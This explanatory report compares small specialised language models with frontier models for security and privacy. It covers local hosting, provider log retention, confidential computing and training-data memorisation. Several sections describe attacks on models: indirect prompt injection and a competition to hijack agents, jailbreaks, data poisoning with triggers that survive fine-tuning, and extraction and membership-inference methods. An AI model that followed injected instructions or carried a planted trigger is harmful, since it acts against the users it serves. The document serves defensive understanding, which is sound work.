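# Are smaller specialised AI models more secure or more private than frontier general-purpose models?

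## What exactly is being compared, and against which threats?

Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, range from compact models that run on a phone to systems that need a rack of specialised processors. An organisation with confidential material has to choose among them, and it will hear conflicting advice. Some people say a small model built for a single job is easier to secure and keep private than a large general-purpose model. Others say the largest models resist attack best, because they are more capable and their developers spend more on defending them.

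A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a law firm's contracts. Some developers publish the finished parameters, also called weights, as a file, so that anyone can download, run and alter the "open-weight" model. Others keep the file and sell hosted access, where the customer's software sends text over the internet to the developer's servers through an interface called an API and gets an answer back. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are usually hosted.

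No agreed parameter count separates small models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which it says included most models below 10 billion parameters in 2025. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) sets the limit at 12 billion and sometimes extends it to 20 billion. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) found no accepted threshold and treats size as relative; most of the small models it discusses have fewer than 1 billion parameters. ITPro's *Are small language models finally having their moment?* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 120 billion parameters, among notable small models. Ten billion is a reasonable working limit, but a finding about "small models"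 may concern models a hundred times smaller than the reader has in mind.

### The claim for small models

In Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, Joel Carusone argues that task-specific models are "easier to secure and manage" because they have fewer access rights, handle less data and behave more predictably. Carusone is a senior vice president at NinjaOne, which sells software for managing and securing workplace devices. Carusone adds that IT staff can audit and isolate these models, and that if one model in a chain fails, the damage is limited, but gives no measurements. These benefits also depend more on how narrowly an organisation deploys a model than on how many parameters it has, so a frontier model with the same few permissions would share at least some of them.

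Birgi Tamersoy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave different reasons in a September 2024 webinar. IT Brew's *The security case for small language models* quotes Tamersoy calling "true local hosting" the primary advantage, since a model on the organisation's own premises or private cloud sends no information outside. Tamersoy also said buyers can know what data a small model was trained on, citing BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Stanford whose training text came from the PubMed database of medical papers. Small size makes local hosting cheaper and a documented training set more manageable, but a small model may still be hosted elsewhere or trained on undocumented data.

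Advocates also cite a forecast by Gartner (2025) that organisations will use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose ones by 2027, but the reasons Gartner gave were accuracy and cost. Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA also argue for small models mostly on grounds of cost and suitability. They put the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for one with 70 to 175 billion. The only data-protection advantage they list is "stronger data control" for models on consumer hardware. NVIDIA has mixed interests because it sells chips for models of every size, but the paper draws on the company's own small models and its software for running models locally. According to a footnote, the views are the authors' own.

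A more careful version comes from the chief technology officer of Tech Mahindra, an IT services company that stands to win this sort of work. *Small Language Models trained for your industry can deliver more*, published in TechRadar, recommends running models of 1 to 13 billion parameters in a company's private environment, but concedes that security depends more on the system's architecture than on its location. Its precautions include machines with no network connection and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect training), neither of which comes with a small model.

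### The claim for frontier models

People who build agents, programs in which a model can read mail, run commands or use other tools, often give the opposite advice. *Prompt injection*, from the documentation for the agent OpenClaw, tells users to pick the newest, best-tier model for any bot that can access files or networks, and warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack with hostile instructions.

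Its main evidence is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026), in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models across 41 scenarios. The attacks worked 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenClaw adds the figures for Anthropic's cheaper tiers, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, and concludes that more capable models within a family are more robust. That may be true, but the difference between developers was much larger than the difference between tiers. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro more than six times as often as against Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three Anthropic models. Since all 13 models were frontier models, the results don't show how a 3-billion-parameter model would have performed.

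The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded. Willison credits the laboratories' training, but still would not deploy such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Even Sharma and Mehta, who want small models as the default for agents, send a task to a frontier model when company policy requires frontier-grade safeguards.

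The claim that frontier models are more secure combines two explanations, their capability and their developers' effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found little sign in the institute's own tests that capability protects a model. Scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. This is compatible with OpenClaw's reading, because tiers from one developer probably receive similar defensive work. GPQA scores are also only a rough stand-in for parameter count.

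The institute found open-weight models particularly hard to safeguard. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and turn off any separate monitoring, and the developer can no longer patch weaknesses in that copy. Some of the security that people attribute to frontier models therefore comes from the hosted service around them.

The same setup can be more private but less secure. A journalist at Android Authority ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on an ageing gaming PC, partly because using a local model seemed prudent for sensitive information. The model proved especially susceptible to hostile instructions.

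### Size, specialisation and place

These arguments conflate how large a model is, how specialised it is, and where it runs. The confusion arises because a small model is cheap to fine-tune and fits on hardware that an ordinary organisation can afford, so the small models people encounter are often specialised and local too. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, note that most reports of models running inside hospitals describe a small model with one specific purpose.

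Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan is an exception to that pattern. Since 14 September 2026 it has run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight general-purpose model with about a trillion parameters, on a single server inside its closed network. The weights take up 595 gigabytes, and the server has eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The hospital processes patient data only inside that network, which ruled out hosted access.

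The opposite combination, a small model on somebody else's computers, is common. The software vendor Red Hat promotes small models partly by saying that they run efficiently in public as well as private clouds. ITPro's article claims "no risk of a security breach" because small models don't need to send data to the cloud, but it also cites an estimate that the cloud drives about 44% of their adoption by businesses. Text sent to a small model in a vendor's data centre crosses the internet just as text sent to a frontier model does.

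Specialisation also varies independently of size. BloombergGPT, a finance model from 2023, had 50 billion parameters, well above the usual limit for a small model. Many small models are general-purpose, and specialising them does not always help. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) compared small general-purpose models with medically trained ones on four benchmark tasks, and the general-purpose models performed better on all four.

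### The threats

Whether a model is "secure" or "private" depends on what needs protecting, and from whom. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they control. Some can only send queries to a model, while others can alter the documents or web pages it processes, insert material into its training data, or change its parameters. The table below applies that scheme to four assets and adds ordinary break-ins, which require no AI-specific techniques.

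| Asset | Attacker | Access needed | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and documents | An outsider who plants text; an intruder or insider where the model runs | Control of a file or page that the model processes; entry to the server or its logs | Prompt injection; reading stored queries |
| Training records | Anyone who can use or copy the model | Queries, or the weights | Membership inference; training-data extraction |
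| Model behaviour | A user, an outsider, or a supplier of data or models | Queries; control of documents, training data or parameters | Jailbreak; prompt injection; poisoning |
| Model weights | An intruder, an insider or a competitor | Entry to the server; sometimes a large number of queries | Theft of the file; reconstruction from answers |

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on patient records from a clinic that treats one disease, confidently inferring that a named person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training-data extraction recovers the text itself, typically by supplying the start of a passage and letting the model continue. It depends on memorisation, which is the model's retention of specific training text. Attackers can extract more when they already know more, and NIST cites researchers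 who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by starting from a single sentence.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the person typing it is the attacker. In prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. A third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model acts on them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

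Poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. An attacker plants material in the training data to change the model's behaviour, for instance so that a certain phrase triggers a chosen response. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains such a trigger and wait for others to download it. NIST cites research in which the trigger still worked after the new owner fine-tuned the model.

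Researchers usually score attacks on behaviour by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, 8,648 of 272,000 attacks succeeded, or 3.2%. Such figures depend on the attackers' skill and on what counts as success. According to OpenClaw, an attack in that competition counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Even when the rate is low, an attacker who can keep trying has a good chance of succeeding eventually. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and OpenClaw cites published rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt.

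### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. It could download a general open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tune it on its own clinical notes and run it in its own server room. The weights would take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one ordinary GPU. Or it could send each patient's notes over the internet to a frontier model, under contract with the developer. Health authorities' rules may allow both options. Alberta Health Services in Canada told its employees in August 2023 to keep confidential information out of unapproved AI programs such as ChatGPT, but a hosted model can be approved.

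Patients' notes pass through another company's systems with the frontier model but stay in the building with the local one. But fine-tuning the small model on those notes may leave parts of them in its weights, and anyone who can query or copy the model can try to recover them. Belcak and colleagues, who recommend using 10,000 to 100,000 examples to turn logged work into a specialist model, advise builders to remove personal and health information first because the finished model could otherwise leak it from one user to another. The frontier model's weights hold none of these notes, provided that the contract forbids training on customers' inputs.

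Tech Mahindra's technology chief suggests asking what an adversary would learn from stolen model weights. The frontier model's weights would be valuable but would reveal nothing about the hospital's patients. The weights of the hospital's own model would fit on a memory stick, and what they revealed about patients would depend on how much the model had memorised.

Either model might also process referral letters from outside, any of which could contain hidden instructions. The risk depends on how well the model resists those instructions and on what it can do if it follows them. A program that only shows a draft to a doctor can do less harm than one that can send mail.

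The two options differ in size, specialisation and location, so if one proves safer, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. To find out, the hospital could change one property at a time. It could test the tuned model against its untuned original on the same server, or move the tuned model to a rented cloud machine and change nothing else.

A hospital could also do what Hokkaido did and run a large general model on its own premises, letting it search local documents when it answers questions. Enda and colleagues put 180 questions about hospital documents to Kimi K2.6. It answered 10.7% correctly without the documents and 97.2% when it could search them. The model was not trained on the documents, so they stay outside its weights and the hospital can withdraw one by deleting the file. The collection consisted of manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines. The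 hospital has yet to connect the system to its patient records, so the result does not show that the method would work as well on clinical notes.

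## Does running a small model locally keep data private?

When a hospital runs a model on its own server, the model's provider can't read its prompts. This improves privacy, but running a large model on the same premises has the same benefit, and neither setup protects the hospital against intruders, forgotten logs or its own staff.

### A prompt's path through a hosted model

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a hosted frontier model and asks it to draft a discharge letter. The hospital's software encrypts the text before sending it, so anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled data. The provider or its contractor then decrypts the request. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses. The provider's servers then process the notes as readable text.

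By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. It does not train on the data unless the customer agrees. Uploaded files can stay on its systems until the customer deletes them. If the model passes data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply. Customers can ask OpenAI to store their data in one of ten regions, but in seven of them, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, OpenAI may still process the text elsewhere.

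Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*. It does this to catch misuse that no single request reveals. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. Under Anthropic's June 2026 rules, its employees could read a conversation only if the customer asked in writing or if it had been flagged for potential serious harm. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using tools that prevented copying and recorded every access.

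Stored conversations can also become evidence in other people's lawsuits. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs for news organisations and other plaintiffs in a copyright case, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that two months later a magistrate judge told the company to produce another 88 million output logs. The 20 million logs did not come from business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so that order would not have covered a hospital using the API. But this was only because of how the parties drew the sample, and an order in a different case could cover any log that a provider still holds.

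### The same prompt on a local machine

With a local model, the notes travel from the doctor's workstation across the hospital's network to a server that the hospital controls. They never reach the provider's machines, staff or logs, so a court order addressed to the provider would not produce them. If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the notes don't have to leave the device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists the advantages of processing data on Apple devices: users control the hardware, researchers can inspect it, and Apple keeps no privileged access.

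The local server still processes prompts as readable text, though, so an intruder who gains administrator rights can read them as they arrive. The program that serves the model may log each request, and a log that nobody has set to expire can easily outlast a provider's 30-day retention period. If the model searches the hospital's documents, the search index holds another copy of them. The search also has to enforce existing permissions, or a receptionist who isn't allowed to open a psychiatric file could get its contents by asking the model. A court can still order the hospital to produce whatever it has kept. A model fine-tuned on patient notes may also hold fragments of those notes in its weights.

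Connected tools can remove the privacy that running a model locally provides. A local model that searches the web sends its search terms out of the building, and these may include a patient's unusual combination of symptoms. Software that calls models can also switch between them. Jeffrey Morgan, chief executive of the local-model software company Ollama, warns in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (2026) that a coding agent can end up sending company data to a provider with poor terms without any developer having chosen it.

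Local hosting therefore protects best against a provider that keeps, reads or has to hand over data. Whether it also reduces the risk of a break-in depends on how well the hospital defends its server compared with the provider. A large provider is a more tempting target because it holds many customers' data, but it can also employ far more security staff than a hospital.

### Size or place?

Who sees the text depends on where a model runs, not on its size. OpenAI's default 30-day logs cover all use of its API, so a request to a compact "nano" model leaves the same kind of record as a request to its flagship. Hokkaido University Hospital runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, inside its closed network, so staff queries stay there. Queries to a rented copy of the same model would leave that network.

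Capability does matter in one respect, because Anthropic's mandatory data retention applies only to models above certain capability thresholds. Customers with zero-retention agreements can keep using earlier Claude models under their old terms. Anthropic's strongest models therefore have weaker default privacy than their predecessors. The company requires retention because of the harm a misused model could do, which is not directly connected to parameter count.

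Small size mainly makes local hosting affordable. A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes. Rounding it to 4 bits cuts that to half a byte, with some loss of accuracy.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Weights at 16 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone or an ordinary laptop | 6 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory, or one consumer GPU |
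| 70 billion | 35 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU, or a high-memory workstation | 140 GB | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| 600 billion | 300 GB | At least four 80 GB GPUs | 1,200 GB | At least fifteen 80 GB GPUs, so in practice two eight-GPU servers |

These figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which increases with longer documents and more simultaneous users. Compressed files also tend to be larger than the formula predicts. *Privacy vs Power*, an account of a 2025 project at Galois, a research company that works for government clients, gives the example of DeepSeek R1. The model has 671 billion parameters and should be 336 GB at 4 bits, but the most compressed version the project found was about 400 GB. Running it would have required at least five 80 GB cards at $10,000 or more each. Newer cards hold more, so a buyer today would need fewer.

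Organisations also have options between a tiny local model and a frontier service. A single data-centre card can hold a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. In Computer Weekly's *Early days for small language models and AI at the edge*, Tal Zarfati of the software company JFrog distinguishes models that an organisation can host in its data centre or private cloud from those that fit on a personal device. A hospital whose concern is outside providers can run a model in its own data centre and doesn't need one small enough for a personal device.

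### Contracts that promise not to keep data

Hosted services vary widely in how they keep and use customers' data. According to Morgan, who has a commercial interest in local models, some openly charge less in return for the right to train on the data. Others promise to store nothing, and many promise not to train on the data but keep it for some days.

Under the strictest terms, called zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and says its staff cannot review their content. It makes an exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

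The zero-retention promise also applies only to customers OpenAI approves, and it excludes several features, including file storage and fine-tuning. To speed up repeated requests, the service may keep an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours. OpenAI can also change the terms by notifying a customer that a particular model no longer qualifies. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted form without human review or, where it sees a severe risk, keep flagged content and let staff read it.

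Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed systems that look for misuse across many requests without holding the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons, and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The system entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees the category and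 severity of an alert but not the text.

With these designs, the provider stores no copy of the text and its employees don't see it. The provider's software still has to read the text to answer it and scan it. The log also remains in the hospital's cloud account, where an intruder could get it or a court could order the hospital to hand it over. Ordinary zero retention would have left no such log with the provider, nor required the hospital to keep one.

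### Hardware that a customer can check

A contract gives the hospital a remedy if the provider breaks it, but no way to check whether that has happened. Some providers therefore use processors that can run a program in an enclave, an area isolated from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact software in the enclave. In the version that Google Cloud offers to developers, the customer's program checks the attestation and then encrypts its prompt so that only the attested server can decrypt it.

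Apple built its Private Cloud Compute on this principle in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. The design has five requirements. The server must use a person's data only to answer the request and keep none of it; technical barriers must enforce the rules; administrators must have no way to access the data while the system runs; attackers must be unable to single out one user's requests; and outside researchers must be able to verify that the servers run the published software. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many existing ones. It added that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the servers just to answer requests, since training on the data would retain some of it.

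In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics processors. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish all of that software for inspection. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

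Google's equivalent for phones is Private AI Compute. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine it, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on the job. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes how a central Google system called Borg Prime, rather than the phone, checks the server's attestation and issues a token. A separate key store decrypts the phone's data only for a server that holds a token.

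Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google as a whole could still expose the data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue tokens to a doctored server. They consider this risk unavoidable because whoever builds the chips could add a hidden way for data to leave. They also found that, under particular conditions, an attacker might use the timing of requests to identify users whose internet addresses the system is meant to hide. They rated this attack hard to carry out, and Google replied that traffic from many users creates enough noise to prevent it.

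Other researchers have studied the AMD secure-processor technology underneath Google's enclaves, which NCC Group's review left out. *SNPeek*, a framework presented at the NDSS security symposium, records which parts of memory a protected program touches. The host machine can observe this even though it cannot read the contents. The researchers tested the framework on real privacy software, including code from the messaging service Signal. Those programs look up or count records, so the work does not show how much of a prompt would leak from a language model. Apple says it does not rely on secure processors alone to stop such attacks.

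CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, an outside review, tested NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor in isolated virtual machines and found that isolation and attestation worked as intended. But part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, had no published source code, so customers could use attestation to confirm which firmware was running but couldn't find out what it did.

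Secure hardware therefore protects a prompt much better than an ordinary server does, but the customer still depends on the companies that design the chips and approve the software. A local server also contains chips designed by other companies, but its owner can disconnect it from the internet, which makes a hidden channel for leaking data much harder to use.

### Computing on encrypted text

Cryptography could in principle remove that dependence. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, then return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. Multi-party computation splits the work among several companies so that none can read the data unless enough of them collude.

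Both techniques are far too slow for large language models. Anderson and colleagues say the best homomorphic methods are "many orders of magnitude" short of the efficiency AI needs. The two techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times as much computation. The reviewers expected practical AI to need unencrypted data for the foreseeable future.

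Encrypted computation takes less time on a small model because there is less arithmetic to do. To produce one token, a word or part of a word, a standard model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. This is about 6 billion operations for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion for one with 600 billion, if the larger model uses all its parameters for each token. If, for illustration, encryption slowed each operation 10,000-fold, a 3-billion-parameter model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would need more than three minutes per token. The larger model does 200 times the work, so it would need about 11 hours per token on the same machine.

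Both speeds are too slow for a discharge letter. Encrypted computation suits much smaller models that read a text once and return a single label or score. Small models have a privacy advantage with encrypted computation that they don't have with secure hardware.

### Letting a local model filter the text

A hospital can also combine the two kinds of model. A small local model finds names, addresses and record numbers in the notes and replaces each with a placeholder. The frontier model drafts the letter from the altered text, and the hospital's software puts the real details back. The provider may still log the text it receives, but that text no longer includes the patient's name.

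How well this works depends on how well the local model finds identifying details. If it caught 99% of them and each set of notes contained 20, about 18% of the sets would still contain at least one when sent (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming independent misses. Removing every name may not be enough, since a rare disease, a small town and an admission date can together identify someone. If the filter removes those as well, the frontier model may lack facts it needs to write a good letter.

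Other designs disguise the text mathematically. In *PrivTune*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested one for customers who want to fine-tune a hosted model on private data. The provider gives the customer's device the model's first layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The device then sends the provider embeddings instead of words. Embeddings alone hide little, because a curious provider can match each one to the token in the vocabulary with the closest embedding. PrivTune therefore adds noise that makes each token's embedding resemble those of tokens only indirectly related to it.

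Liu and colleagues tested PrivTune against six attacks on five datasets. With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a dataset of film-review sentences, PrivTune cut the attacks' success rate to 10% while performance on the task fell by 3.33%. That is a good trade-off for film reviews, but there are reasons to doubt it would hold for medical notes. RoBERTa has well under a billion parameters, and the test covered fine-tuning, not everyday prompts. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not know how the system chose its noise. Because PrivTune adds less noise to tokens that matter more to the task, a word such as a diagnosis might receive less protection than the words around it.

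### What staying local costs in quality

A project at Galois shows how much less capable local models could be in 2025. An intern there had to turn written descriptions of systems into working simulators, but couldn't use the most powerful hosted models because much of the material was classified or controlled. Much of the information was in diagrams. In early tests, cloud models read both the diagrams and the text inside them, while local models with 70 billion parameters could only describe a diagram's shape. The local models often spent as much time correcting the format of their output as solving the problem. Galois concluded that supervising them took at least as long as writing the code by hand. Fine-tuning might have helped, but someone would have had to label at least a few hundred examples.

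Open models have improved a lot since then. Morgan reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scores within 0.6 points of Anthropic's Opus 5 on coding tasks at about a thirteenth of the cost. However, Morgan is selling the alternative, and coding scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles discharge letters. An open model may also be far too large for a laptop, so this result doesn't show that small models come close to Opus 5 in quality.

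One of Ollama's customers, a financial technology company, moved most of its routine engineering work to open models, kept frontier models for complex problems, and cut its token costs by 30%. A hospital that divided its work the same way would send its most complicated cases to an outside provider, and patients with complicated cases are often the easiest to identify from their notes.

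## Do larger models memorise more of their training data?

Larger models memorise more than smaller ones when developers train them on the same data in the same way. But the choice of data and training method often matters more than size, and a small model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can memorise a far larger share of it than a large model memorises of the web. Keeping a model on a hospital's own server protects prompts from an outside provider, but it doesn't stop the model from memorising patient notes during fine-tuning.

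### How extraction tests work

To test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and lets it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. If the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as memorised.

The test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which applied it, with openings of different lengths, to four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four had trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. The share of passages that a model completed rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. This log-linear relationship fitted the four models almost perfectly (R² = 0.998).

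Guessing explains only a small part of larger models' success at completing passages from their training data. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same openings to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

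The 19-point figure comes from a sample chosen to contain a lot of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token passages 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the 125-million-parameter model. The larger model was 48 times the size but reproduced less than twice as much of this ordinary text.

### Differences between model families

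Newer models also memorise more as they get larger. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 models from six families 32-token openings from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 tokens. Larger models memorised more within each family, but rates differed between families by up to 100 times. StarCoder, which trained only on computer code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. The first generation of OLMo, a general-purpose family, had the lowest. The third generation of OLMo had a lower rate than the second at the same model size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set of 6 trillion tokens.

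Memorisation also grew more slowly at larger sizes in at least one family, the Pythia models, all trained on the Pile. The 160-million-parameter version reproduced 2,278 of the sampled passages and the 1-billion version 8,368. The 12-billion version reproduced 10,647, only 27% more than the 1-billion version.

StarCoder is a specialised model, so its high rate of memorisation is relevant to the hospital. Chen and colleagues sampled 300,000 passages from each category of text, and their counts imply that the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder reproduced about 6.8% of its sample, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia reproduced about 0.2%. Code is easier to memorise than prose, which explains much of this gap, but Pythia reproduced only 2.8% of the code in its own training data. StarCoder therefore memorised more than twice the share of its code that Pythia did, despite being a twelfth of the size.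 The two model families trained on different collections of code, so specialisation may not be the only reason.

The largest model in this comparison had 32 billion parameters. The developers of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama don't publish their pretraining data, and neither do frontier developers, so outsiders can't run the same test on their models. Any claim about how much a frontier model memorises is therefore an extrapolation from smaller ones.

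### How much a model can store

An extraction test counts passages, but doesn't show how much information a model could hold in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits. Their method relies on the fact that a good predictor can compress text: the more probable a model considers a passage, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. They define the "unintended memorisation" of a passage x as

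H(x | reference model) − H(x | reference model and trained model)

where H is the number of bits needed to encode x. The reference model stands for general knowledge of the language. Subtracting it separates memorisation from generalisation, which is the ability to predict text from patterns that hold across many examples.

A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to encode, because the reference model can't predict it. If the trained model gives the correct number a probability of one half, encoding it takes only 1 bit, and the model has memorised 32 bits about that number. The answer to a sum wouldn't count in the same way, because a model that can do arithmetic could predict the answer without having seen it.

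Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They enlarged the dataset until the amount a model stored stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT-2. These models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions assumes that the trend continues.

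They then used the figure to predict how well membership inference would work on models trained on ordinary text. The predictions are scores where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives four of their checks on larger models.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.96 |
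| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 |

The larger model has about 12.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one. When it also had 12.6 times as much data, the attack worked about equally well on both. When either model had nine times as much data, the attack did little better than guessing. In these tests, the attack's success depended on how much capacity the model had for each piece of data.

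### One model, two datasets

Suppose the hospital downloads a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of web text. It then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 patient notes of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens, using each note five times.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is 0.0018 bits per token of web text, so the model can have stored at most a tiny fraction of the text word for word. For the notes, it is 720 bits per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no token needs more than about 16 bits, so the complete notes would take up at most 78 million bits, or about 2% of the model's capacity.

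The calculation shows only that the notes could fit, because the weights already hold what the model learned from the web, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily store everything there is room for. Even so, choosing a small model gives little protection here, because the notes fit easily into a 1-billion-parameter model as well as a 600-billion-parameter model with 600 times the capacity.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely. Each note makes up one ten-thousandth of the fine-tuning data, and the model is trained on it five times. Appearing once in the web text, the same note would have been one four-billionth of the total. Notes also repeat one another, and if doctors had copied a paragraph into 100 notes, the model would be trained on it 500 times. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, given 150 tokens of context, could complete 53.6%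 of passages that occurred 100 times in the Pile.

Complex text is usually harder for models to memorise, but frequent repetition in training can remove this difference. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) tested models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters on passages of varying structural complexity. The models memorised fewer complex passages than simpler ones when the passages occurred rarely in training, but complexity made almost no difference when they occurred very often.

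Models can memorise some text after seeing it only a few times. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the Pythia models reproduced some passages that had occurred five times or fewer. The researchers traced how each step of training changed the models' predictions. Learning from other text kept weakening the models' memory of frequent passages, which had to be repeated to stay memorised, but hardly affected the rare passages that the models had memorised. A patient's notes may therefore be at risk even if they appear only once.

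### Does size matter in fine-tuning?

Two studies of fine-tuning seem to disagree about whether larger models memorise more. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect of size when training stopped at the point where the model predicted unseen examples best. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) found that memorisation increased steadily with size. Differences in training explain at least part of the disagreement.

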